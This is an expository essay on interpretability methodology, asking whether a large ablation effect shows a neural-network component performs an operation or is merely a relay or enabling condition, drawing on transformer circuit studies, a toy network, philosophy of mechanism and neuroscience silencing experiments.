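# Does a large effect under ablation show that a component is a mechanism or only a bottleneck?

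## What an ablation is and what is inferred from it

Ablation is a basic experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A researcher replaces the activation of one part of the network (the numbers that part produces while the network processes an input) with a value that lacks its normal information about that input, then measures how much the output changes. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. In those studies, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers damage a region of the brain and, if behaviour suffers, assume that the region helps to produce it.

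Many researchers take a large change in behaviour under ablation as a sign that the part is a mechanism, meaning that it performs one of the operations that explain the behaviour. But a network can also depend heavily on a part that performs none of those operations, called a bottleneck, much as a calculator depends on its battery. Whether a large ablation effect can distinguish the two depends on several premises that usually go unstated.

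### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of the transformer that much later work adopts. At each position in the text, the network maintains a long vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, and layers affect one another only through it.

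Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, combines the information at those positions according to the weights, and writes a transformed version of the result to the current position. Separate matrices determine the weights and what the head copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP block processes each position separately, passing its contents through a set of neurons with a nonlinear response. A head, an MLP block, a single neuron and a direction in activation space each count as a component because a researcher can intervene on each separately.

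After the last layer the network normalises the stream, which means roughly that it divides the stream by a measure of its own size, and compares the result with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token *t* is then, up to a constant,

logit(*t*) = *w*ₜ · (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / σ

where the *c*'s are the outputs of the components, *w*ₜ is the stored vector for *t*, and σ is the normalisation factor. Because the components enter as a sum, each has its own share of the logit, *w*ₜ · *c*ᵢ / σ. The shares stay independent only while σ stays fixed. In a real run σ depends on every component, so changing one of them slightly rescales the shares of all the others.

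### Replacing a component

Causal inference has a notation for the experiment. The expression do(*A* := *a*) means that the researcher sets component *A* to the value *a*, whatever its inputs would have made it, and lets everything after it run as usual. The intervention cuts the connections into *A* and leaves the connections out of it intact. If *Y*(*x*) is some measure of the output on input *x*, the effect of the ablation is

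*Y*(*x* | do(*A* := *a*)) − *Y*(*x*).

The researcher chooses the value *a*, and Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on an input that differs from the original only in the information that the task requires, such as the same sentence with different names. The measured damage can vary greatly with this choice.

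The question an ablation answers can change with the value that replaces the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An activation inside the model might carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, or that the sentence states a location. Zeroing the activation removes all of this information. Replacing it with its value on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and preserves the rest, while a value from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language and preserves the landmark. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, so it removes only the information that varies across that dataset. If every sentence in the dataset is completed by a name, the replacement still carries the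 information that a name comes next.

### Direct and total effect

A component can affect a logit directly, by adding to it, or indirectly, by writing something that later components use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with standard definitions from causal inference. To measure the direct effect, the researcher replaces the component's output and freezes every other component's output at its original value, so that only the component's own contribution to the logit changes. To measure the total effect, the researcher replaces the component's output and lets everything after it respond.

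Three imaginary networks each have a component *A*, a later component *B* that reads *A*'s output, and other parts that together always add 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. The table gives that logit for each network, with the normalisation factor fixed. The last two columns give the size of the drop.

| Behaviour of *A* and *B* | Intact | *A* zeroed, *B* frozen | *A* zeroed, *B* responds | Direct effect | Total effect |
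|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* adds 2.0; *B* adds 1.0 when *A* is active | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| *A* adds 2.0; *B* adds 1.5 only when *A* is missing | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| *A* adds nothing itself; *B* adds 2.0 when *A* is active | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

All three patterns have counterparts in real models. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing early layers had large total effects although those layers had almost no direct effect, as in the bottom row. The middle row shows self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the direct and total effects. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

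An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which combines *A*'s contribution with the reaction of everything downstream, and one number cannot separate the two.

### The name mover heads

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" is "John". Predicting it is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. The best-known analysis of this task is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper proposed a circuit, a small set of components responsible for the behaviour. By 2024 this circuit was the most studied of any in a language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

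Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 generated prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two advantages of this measure. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. And because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the logit difference is the sum of their contributions, apart from the effect of normalisation.

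The proposed circuit contains 26 heads and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. Others carry a signal to the end of the sentence that steers attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads, which act at the final position, then attend to the other name and copy it into the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero).

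Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers on the basis of several kinds of experiment. They first replaced each head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the head's route to the logits. They froze the other attention heads but not the MLP blocks, so "direct" is slightly looser here than in the definition above. Replacing the output of any of the three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, the heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Finally, the researchers passed names through each head's copying weights alone, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average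 head.

Only the first of these experiments replaces anything, and it identified the three heads out of 144. The claim that they copy names is based on the other experiments.

### From a large effect to a function

Published work often states the first part of the inference explicitly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have contributed causally, and rates head ablation as the strongest available method for establishing causal relationships in neural networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers removed the few nodes that made up their circuits, saw performance collapse, and concluded that the circuits were necessary for the tasks. According to McGrath and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos suggested in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*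 (2020) that ablation is a gold standard for evidence in the field.

Causal contribution and necessity are fairly modest conclusions. It takes more to show what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and point out that one and the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of a component's job. Written out in full, the argument from a large effect to a function looks like this:

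1. Replacing *A* changes the output greatly.
2. The change comes from losing what *A* contributed, and not from the value put in its place or from a position where any disturbance does damage.
3. The change runs through the computation that the network performs on natural inputs.
4. *A*'s contribution is particular to this behaviour.
5. The contribution is an operation, and not the passing on of a result or general support.

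Therefore *A* performs an operation that explains the behaviour.

An ablation directly measures only premise 1, and even that measurement can go wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small. The program acted after the attention block had mixed the outputs of its 12 heads, so it deleted a slice of the mixture instead of one head's output. On a task of repeating a four-word sequence, its scores for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with those of a corrected version (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The measure of performance matters too. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy on them.

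*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary result that strongly supports premise 1 but not the others. Zeroing one attention head cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.4% to 2.6%. In a second model, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. The researchers did not conclude that these were reasoning heads, which seems right for two reasons. In the second model, they also ablated three early-layer heads picked at random, and ablating one of those lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, which leaves premise 2 open. They also had not checked whether the models had stopped reasoning or had only stopped producing answers in a usable format, which leaves premise 4 open.

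Premise 2 also rules out ablations that add a misleading signal. Suppose the answer to a sentence in the IOI task is "John", and a researcher replaces the output of head 9.9 with its output on a sentence whose answer is "Mary". The network loses a push towards "John" and gains a push towards "Mary" that the original sentence never produced. Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing, and only deletion reflects what the head contributed.

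Premise 3, which concerns the route, can fail because a replacement value may put later layers into a state that no ordinary text produces. What those layers then do need not reflect how the network normally does the task. Premise 4 can fail because removing a head that helps the model process English of any kind will lower the IOI score, even if the head has no particular role in handling indirect objects. Huang's corrected ablation identified five heads whose removal hurt copying far more than removing random heads did. The evidence that the damage was specific to copying was weak, and weaker still in a larger rerun, and Huang declined to say that the heads compute the copying.

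Premise 5 is the furthest from anything an ablation measures. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it reads the combination. Replacing either with its value on random words breaks the completion. The two ablations give the same result, even though the head only delivers a word and the neuron maps the pair to the answer. Premise 5 nearly states the conclusion, so it needs support other than the size of the effect. For the name movers, that support came from the attention and copying measurements. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should not assign a component a meaning without interventions designed to test that meaning, even if the component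 matters to behaviour, holds readable information and can be ablated reversibly.

Researchers also infer from a small effect that a component is unimportant. Miller and colleagues state the intuition behind both inferences, which is that deleting important parts should damage performance and deleting unimportant parts should preserve it. The inference from a small effect is valid only if the measure has room to fall, the replacement differs from the original value, and no other component can stand in for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda compare components that can stand in for each other to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough, so removing one changes nothing. The name movers fail this last condition. When Wang and colleagues replaced all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

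## Mechanisms, relays and enabling conditions

The last premise in the argument from a large effect to a function rules out two kinds of bottleneck, relays and enabling conditions. A relay passes on a result computed earlier without transforming it. An enabling condition makes a steady contribution that the computation needs in order to run but that does not determine the result. Strictly speaking, a mechanism is the whole set of organised parts and operations that produce a behaviour, but the word is also shorthand for a single component that performs one of those operations.

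### A network with one of each

A network small enough to work out by hand can contain all three. It receives two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either +1 or −1, and its task is to output their product, which is +1 if the inputs match and −1 if they differ. It has three units, *v*, *r* and *g*, and an output *y*:

*v* = *x*₁ · *x*₂,  *r* = *v*,  *g* = 1,  *y* = *g* · *r*

Unit *v* computes the product, so it is a mechanism. Unit *r* copies *v*, so it is a relay. Unit *g* is 1 for every input, and the output is zero without it, so it is an enabling condition. The score is the correct margin, the output multiplied by the right answer. A margin of 0 means the output favours neither answer, and −1 means the output is wrong. The intact network has a margin of 1 on all four possible inputs.

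Setting any one of the three units to zero makes *y* zero, so the margin falls from 1 to 0 on every input. Zero ablation therefore gives the same result for the unit that computes the answer, the unit that copies it and the unit that never responds to the inputs.

Mean ablation does better with *g*. Since *g* is 1 on all four inputs, replacing it with its average changes nothing. The values of *v* and *r* are each +1 on two inputs and −1 on the other two, so their averages are 0, and replacing either with its average does as much damage as zeroing it. Resample ablation gives the same pattern. A resampled *g* is still 1, but a replacement for *v* or *r* drawn at random from the four inputs is right only half the time, so the margin averages 0.

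The good result for *g* depends on the dataset. Suppose *g* were 1 on this task and 0 on everything else, and half of the dataset were other material. The mean of *g* would then be 0.5, so mean ablation would halve the margin and *g* would appear to carry part of the answer.

Ablating *v* gives the same results as ablating *r* on any dataset. Measuring direct effects is more misleading, because it makes *r* look like the source of the answer when *r* only copies what *v* computed. If a researcher zeroes *v* and freezes *r* at its original value, the output does not change, so *v* has a direct effect of 0. Zeroing *r* has a direct effect of 1.

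What separates *v* from *r* is what each receives and what could take its place. The product already exists upstream of *r*, since it is the very number that *r* reads. It does not exist upstream of *v*, because neither input on its own gives any clue to whether the two match. Accordingly, a plain wire can stand in for *r* and the margin stays at 1. No such stand-in works for *v*. Suppose that a researcher replaces *v* with a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂ + *c*. Multiplying by the right answer, *x*₁·*x*₂, gives the margin:

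*a*·*x*₂ + *b*·*x*₁ + *c*·*x*₁·*x*₂

(The squares vanish because *x*₁² and *x*₂² are both 1.) Over the four inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and their product each average to zero, so the average margin is 0 for any *a*, *b* and *c*. The table gives the average margin after each replacement.

| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Resampled | Fixed at 1 | Replaced by a copy of what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
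| *v* (computes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (copies) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *g* (enables) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | it reads nothing |

Only the last column distinguishes *v* from *r*, and it does so only because the replacement can do nothing but copy. A replacement that could multiply could also take over from *v*. Similarly, the two inputs together contain the product, in the sense that anyone who can multiply can recover it from them. Calling *r* a relay means that the result reaches it in a form that later parts of the network could use without further computation. Showing this in a real model takes further tests, because a component there reads hundreds or thousands of numbers and may do several things with them.

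### Which parts belong to a mechanism

Philosophers of science ask a similar question about brains and bodies, namely which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a behaviour and which merely accompany it or keep the system alive. Carl Craver gave an influential answer in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). In Craver's account, a part belongs to the mechanism if it is "constitutively relevant" to the behaviour, meaning that its activity is one of the activities that make up the behaviour.

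*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for instance, backs away when something touches its head. Certain touch-sensitive neurons, motor neurons and muscles contribute to this, and much of the rest of the worm does not. Under this definition, the worm has mechanisms for backing away and for the other things it does, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole.

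Craver's account rests on three kinds of experiment common in neuroscience. In an interference experiment, a researcher destroys or inhibits a worm's touch neuron, touches the worm and sees whether it still retreats. In a stimulation experiment, the researcher stimulates the neuron with an electric current and sees whether the worm retreats without being touched. In an activation experiment, the researcher touches the worm and records whether the neuron fires during the retreat.

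Ablating a component of a neural network is an interference experiment. In an activation experiment, researchers would vary the input and record the component. In a stimulation experiment, they would set the component to its value on a different input and see whether the output changes to the answer for that input. Unlike interference, stimulation can show which answer the activity favours. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, describes work in which researchers electrically stimulated neurons while a monkey sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating area AL biased the monkey towards the category that matched the sound frequency those neurons preferred, but stimulating area ML did not.

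Craver combined the experiments into a criterion called mutual manipulability. A component is constitutively relevant to a behaviour if it is part of the system, some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses two of Craver's examples, which show why the influence has to run both ways. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop the person from performing it, so blood flow is a by-product. A person whose heart has stopped cannot complete a word from its first few letters, but being asked to complete a word does not make the heart beat. Craver therefore classed the heart as a background condition and not as a component, a distinction that an interference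 experiment alone could not have made.

As worded, the criterion is less decisive than these examples suggest. Craver wrote that success in both directions is enough to include a part and failure in both is enough to exclude one. Craver and colleagues confirm that a part that passes in only one direction remains undecided, and the heart would seem to be such a part. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver excluded blood flow after a failure in just one direction, as if success in both were also necessary.

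### Intervening on a whole and its parts

A more serious objection concerns what it means to change a behaviour as a whole. Craver took his notion of intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, an ideal intervention on X to test its effect on Y must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Otherwise, the researcher could not tell which route had produced the result.

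Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that no intervention on a whole can be ideal with respect to its parts. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. The movement consists of these events, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Anything that causes the movement therefore also acts on some part of it without going through the movement as a whole. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it affects several things at once. They conclude that, on Woodward's original theory, mutual manipulability has an unwelcome result, either that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything or that constitution is just a form of causation.

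Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, accepted that many of the relations between a mechanism and its components are causal, and Craver and colleagues built their 2021 revision on a similar idea. They point out that researchers intervene on the input that starts a behaviour, not on the whole behaviour. A researcher touches the worm's head, measures a neuron during the process and then watches the worm retreat. The touch, the neuron's activity and the retreat are separate events, so ordinary causal experiments can test how they are related. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output, a relation Craver and colleagues call causal betweenness.

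Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions that are jointly sufficient:

1. Preventing the part's activity while starting the process alters or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the part's activity produces the output.
3. Starting the process sets off the part's activity on occasions when the output also occurs.
4. The part's activity is of the same kind in all these experiments, and its values fall within overlapping ranges.

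The fourth condition excludes pairs of experiments that mislead because they activate a component in different ways. Suppose touching a worm makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and a researcher makes the worm turn by driving that neuron with a steady 80 pulses a second. The second experiment does not show that the bursts make the worm turn. The strength of the activation can also differ. Brushing the worm's head raises a touch neuron's firing rate, and forcing that neuron to fire at an extreme rate can kill it, but brushing the head cannot kill it. In a neural network, pushing a component's activation far outside its usual range may likewise reveal little about what the component normally does.

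In the toy network, *v* and *r* both meet all four conditions. Zeroing either removes the answer, and setting either to +1 makes the output +1 whatever the inputs are. Both also change with the inputs in normal operation, taking the same values that the researcher imposes. Unit *g* meets only the first condition. It never changes with the inputs, and setting it to 1 does nothing because it is already 1. Setting *g* to −1 would reverse every answer, which might look like a successful stimulation experiment, but the matching requirement excludes it because *g* never takes that value in normal operation. Together, the three experiments distinguish *g* from the other two units, which zero ablation alone does not, but they do not distinguish the unit that computes from the unit that copies.

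### Background conditions

Craver and colleagues hold that a part can fail a test and still be relevant. Their example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But altering the bracket cannot drive the bicycle along a flat road, and pedalling does not change the bracket. Much like *g*, the bracket meets the first condition and fails the others. Craver and colleagues still count it as part of the drive train. They argue that every mechanism needs stable structures of this kind, and that experiments designed to detect change will miss them because the mechanism depends on their not changing.

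Baumgartner and Casini reply that this makes the idea of causal betweenness incoherent. They compare the bracket to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if oxygen is present, but the match does not cause the oxygen. The two are separate causes of the fire, and neither lies between the other and the fire. Likewise, the bracket does not lie causally between pedalling and moving, since pedalling has no effect on it. If the definition also allowed anything that modulates the process, then gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road would all be parts of the mechanism of cycling. Restricting the candidates to parts of the bicycle would solve this, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the idea of a whole acting object to avoid the earlier objection.

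Baumgartner and Casini also consider two narrower readings of causal betweenness. If it means only that some causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, one interference or stimulation experiment plus one activation experiment would establish it, and the matching requirement would be unnecessary. If it means that a signal travels along the whole path, even meeting all four conditions is not enough. They prove this with an example in which an input can reach an output through either of two intermediate parts, Φ and Ω, and the surroundings can be in any of three states. Φ responds to the input only in state 3, and the output responds to Φ only in states 1 and 2. An interference experiment in state 1, a stimulation experiment in state 2 and an activation experiment in state 3 all succeed, with matching values, but no signal passes from the input through Φ to the output in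 any state.

Researchers studying neural networks can make the same error, because the prompts in a dataset differ as the three states do. A component might respond to the relevant information on some prompts and affect the answer only on others. Averages over the dataset would then suggest that the component carries that information to the answer, even though it doesn't do so on any single prompt. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the surroundings fixed, holding the alternative route at the value it would have had anyway, and testing whether a change in the input still reaches the output. Researchers do something similar when they freeze other components to measure a direct effect.

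Their theory of constitution, No De-Coupling, bases its definition on the objection about fat-handed interventions. A part is a constituent of a phenomenon if it belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also acts on at least one member of the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers consider. Baumgartner and Casini say that this definition excludes the bicycle's bracket. It includes both of a person's kidneys, even though removing one does not change the blood's concentration while the other compensates.

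Whether a background condition counts as part of the mechanism therefore depends on the account. Craver's 2007 use of mutual manipulability excludes the heart, the 2021 account by Craver and colleagues includes the bracket, and Baumgartner and Casini's account excludes it. More importantly for ablation, all three accounts require more than an interference experiment to count a part as belonging to the mechanism.

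They disagree about whether constitution is anything more than causation. Baumgartner and Casini hold that the 2021 revision gives up a distinct relation between wholes and parts, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on nerve impulses. It argues that experiments meeting the 2021 conditions establish causal mediation, in which one event affects another through an intermediate one, and that mechanistic explanations lose nothing if researchers establish only that. The dispute has little bearing on the toy network, because *r* mediates between the inputs and the output as fully as *v* does, whether or not belonging to a mechanism requires more than mediation.

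### When copying is the operation

Under the 2021 criterion, a relay is part of the mechanism, and there are good reasons to accept this. A touch neuron in the worm's head has to send its signal through intervening networks to reach the motor neurons, and an explanation that left those networks out would not show how the signal gets there. The argument is at least as strong for transformers, where attention heads move information between positions. An explanation that dismissed every copying head as a mere bottleneck would omit much of what these networks do.

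Whether a component is a mechanism or a relay depends on the stated claim about its function. The component *r* is a relay relative to the claim that it works out whether the inputs match, because that claim is false. But it is a mechanism for carrying the answer to the output, since it does this by copying. Even *g* helps explain why the network produces any output at all, though not why the output is +1 rather than −1.

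The name mover heads in GPT-2 small illustrate the difference between a mechanism and a relay. Evidence from their attention and copying weights directly supports the claim that they bring the chosen name to the output. The claim that they detect which name has occurred twice is wrong, because they are downstream of that detection and only use its result. A large ablation effect is compatible with both claims, so it cannot distinguish between them.

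Evidence that a part performs a particular operation often comes from studying what it does with its inputs. Aizawa argues in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies* that scientists frequently identify components this way, without paired interventions on parts and wholes. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported cells in the frog's retina that fire more when light falls on the centre of the patch they respond to and less when light falls on its surroundings. He used them to explain an illusion in which a white spot looks brighter on black than on grey. A grey surround would inhibit the cells, so they would fire less and the spot would look duller. Barlow based this explanation on the cells' known behaviour and had not interfered with the cells of any frog experiencing the illusion.

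Aizawa's other example is an experiment by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who held the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane fixed and measured the current. The initial current flowed inwards when the surrounding fluid contained sodium, outwards when it did not, and inwards again when they restored the sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley inferred that the membrane had become permeable to sodium ions, whose movements they could not measure directly. Such an inference depends on background knowledge and on how well rival explanations fit the results, so it can go wrong in ways that a clean intervention cannot. But unlike an interference experiment on its own, it concerns what the part does.

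### Permissive and instructive brain areas

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction, using terms borrowed from the study of genes and molecules. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) defines a brain circuit as permissive if a behaviour requires its activity at the time but the circuit provides no essential information for the computations or memories involved. A circuit is instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. By these definitions, *g* is permissive, while *v* and *r* are both instructive because the output unit has no other source for the product. The distinction therefore helps identify enabling conditions but does not separate relays from mechanisms.

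Otchy and colleagues tested whether temporarily silencing a brain area reveals its normal function. They trained rats to press a lever twice at a set interval, usually 700 milliseconds. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after researchers destroy their motor cortex. In five trained rats, Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the preferred forelimb. Performance dropped sharply and the movements lost their form, even though the drug directly affected much less tissue than the lesions had destroyed.

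One rat received the weakest dose and still lost the skill. The researchers later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, and ten days after the operation it performed as it had before. In another five rats, they briefly stimulated the motor cortex with light as the animal first pressed the lever. This also disrupted the skill, even though the same stimulation caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

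Otchy and colleagues found the same contradiction in zebra finches. The brain area Nif excites another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the bird's song. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much as before. In five other birds, the team silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young finches or the songs of adults without HVC. To check whether the drug had caused this by leaking into HVC, the team injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, in five birds, and the song did not change.

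The resemblance to birds without HVC suggested that silencing Nif was disrupting HVC. The researchers therefore recorded from HVC in 11 birds while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. Their main analysis used the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif. HVC's background activity fell immediately, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. The birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day their songs were reliably normal. By the third, the pattern of HVC activity during song differed from the original by no more than the normal drift of the recordings. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more when more of Nif was destroyed, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude, which is evidence that the loss of Nif caused the disruption, and not the current itself.

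Otchy and colleagues used a computer model to suggest how HVC could recover. They represented HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which triggers the next and also receives input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. The chain worked again once the model adjusted each neuron to bring its firing back towards the usual level. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers could not exclude other explanations. Relearning is unlikely, because the birds' song and the rats' movements both returned in their original form, and the rats had no practice in between.

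The evidence about the cause is stronger for the birds than for the rats. Nobody had yet mapped the circuits behind the rats' skill, so Otchy and colleagues could not record from the downstream area that the silencing presumably disrupted. "Permissive" also describes an area's role in a particular behaviour, not the area in general. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task, and young finches need Nif to learn songs by imitation.

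Silencing Nif had a large total effect on the song because a downstream component needed Nif's input to keep working. In the model, that input varied over time. An enabling component's contribution may therefore vary even though it does not determine the result. If it varies across a dataset, replacing it with an average could do damage, even though mean ablation of *g* was harmless.

### Silencing the same area in three stages

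Recovery after a lesion does not by itself show that an area was permissive, because the area may have been instructive and another area may have learned to take its place. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes this ambiguity in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. The researchers trained mice to lick when a striped pattern appeared on a screen and measured the faintest contrast that each mouse could reliably detect. After they removed V1 in seven mice, performance fell and then partly recovered over about a week. Many neurons in the connected part of the thalamus had also died, so some of the lasting deficit could have come from damage outside V1.

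To separate the explanations, Quintana and colleagues used light to silence V1 reversibly in 13 mice. They silenced it first on a third of the trials in each session, then throughout every session for six days, then on a third of the trials again. If V1 had merely kept a downstream area in working order, that area should have adjusted during the six days, and silencing V1 on some trials should no longer have impaired performance afterwards. If the deficit returned, that would suggest that the mice normally used V1 to do the task.

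Occasional silencing severely impaired detection in the first stage. During the second stage the mice recovered, although recordings from other sessions showed that continuous light suppressed V1's activity by about 76%. Quintana and colleagues say that the mice had already recovered on the first full day, but the statistics in their text and figure legend disagree about that day. By the sixth day, when the researchers next made the comparison, performance under continuous silencing did not differ significantly from performance on unsilenced trials. When occasional silencing resumed, the deficit returned at once, and by the end of the third stage it was as large as it was originally. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and that mice use another route when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

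Alternatively, a downstream area may have adjusted to the loss of V1 and then lost the adjustment between sessions, when V1 was active again. In that case, the mice should have started each day of continuous silencing badly and improved during the session. Instead, their success rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, though it rests on failing to find a difference in 13 animals. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the computation V1 performs. An area that passed on essential visual information with little change would be instructive by the definition of Otchy and colleagues, and should produce the same three results.

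Neither experiment carries over directly to an artificial network, because a network with frozen weights cannot recover over time. HVC adjusted to the loss of Nif over hours and days, and that recovery revealed Nif's role. Later components in a frozen network may compensate within a single run, but they will not gradually adapt to a missing input across runs. Training the network further after the ablation would let it adapt, but relearning could then explain any recovery, which is the ambiguity that Quintana and colleagues set out to remove. A researcher can instead supply the missing input by hand. In the toy network, holding *g* at 1 restores the answers, much as the adjustment in HVC restored the song. No fixed value of *v* or *r* restores them, because both have to change with the inputs.

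## What replaces the component, and how much damage that causes

In the toy network, zeroing the always-on unit *g* destroys every answer, but setting it to its mean changes nothing, so the whole difference comes from the replacement value. Anyone relying on premise 2, that the damage comes from losing what the component contributed, needs to know how much of the damage the replacement caused.

### Two sources of damage

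Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that has two possible inputs, *x* and *x*′, each with its own label. The classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish them, and when intact it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value for *x*′ while the classifier processes *x*, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second also gives the classifier false information about its input.

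A replacement can also do damage without pointing to any particular answer. It may contradict the information that other components carry about the input, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson count this as spoofing too.

A short calculation shows how the usual methods differ. Suppose a component adds a number to the output, everything after it is linear, and the researcher measures damage as the squared change in the output. Across the dataset, the number has mean μ and variance σ². Replacing it with a constant *a* then causes average damage of

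σ² + (*a* − μ)²

Suppose a component's value has mean μ and variance σ², and damage is the mean squared change in that value. Mean ablation then causes damage of σ², and zero ablation causes σ² + μ². Resampling causes 2σ², because the original and the replacement vary independently. If the value is 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, the mean is 10 and the variance is 1, so the damage is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 101 for zeroing. All three methods remove the component's information about the current input, but nearly all of the damage from zeroing comes from losing the steady contribution of 10.

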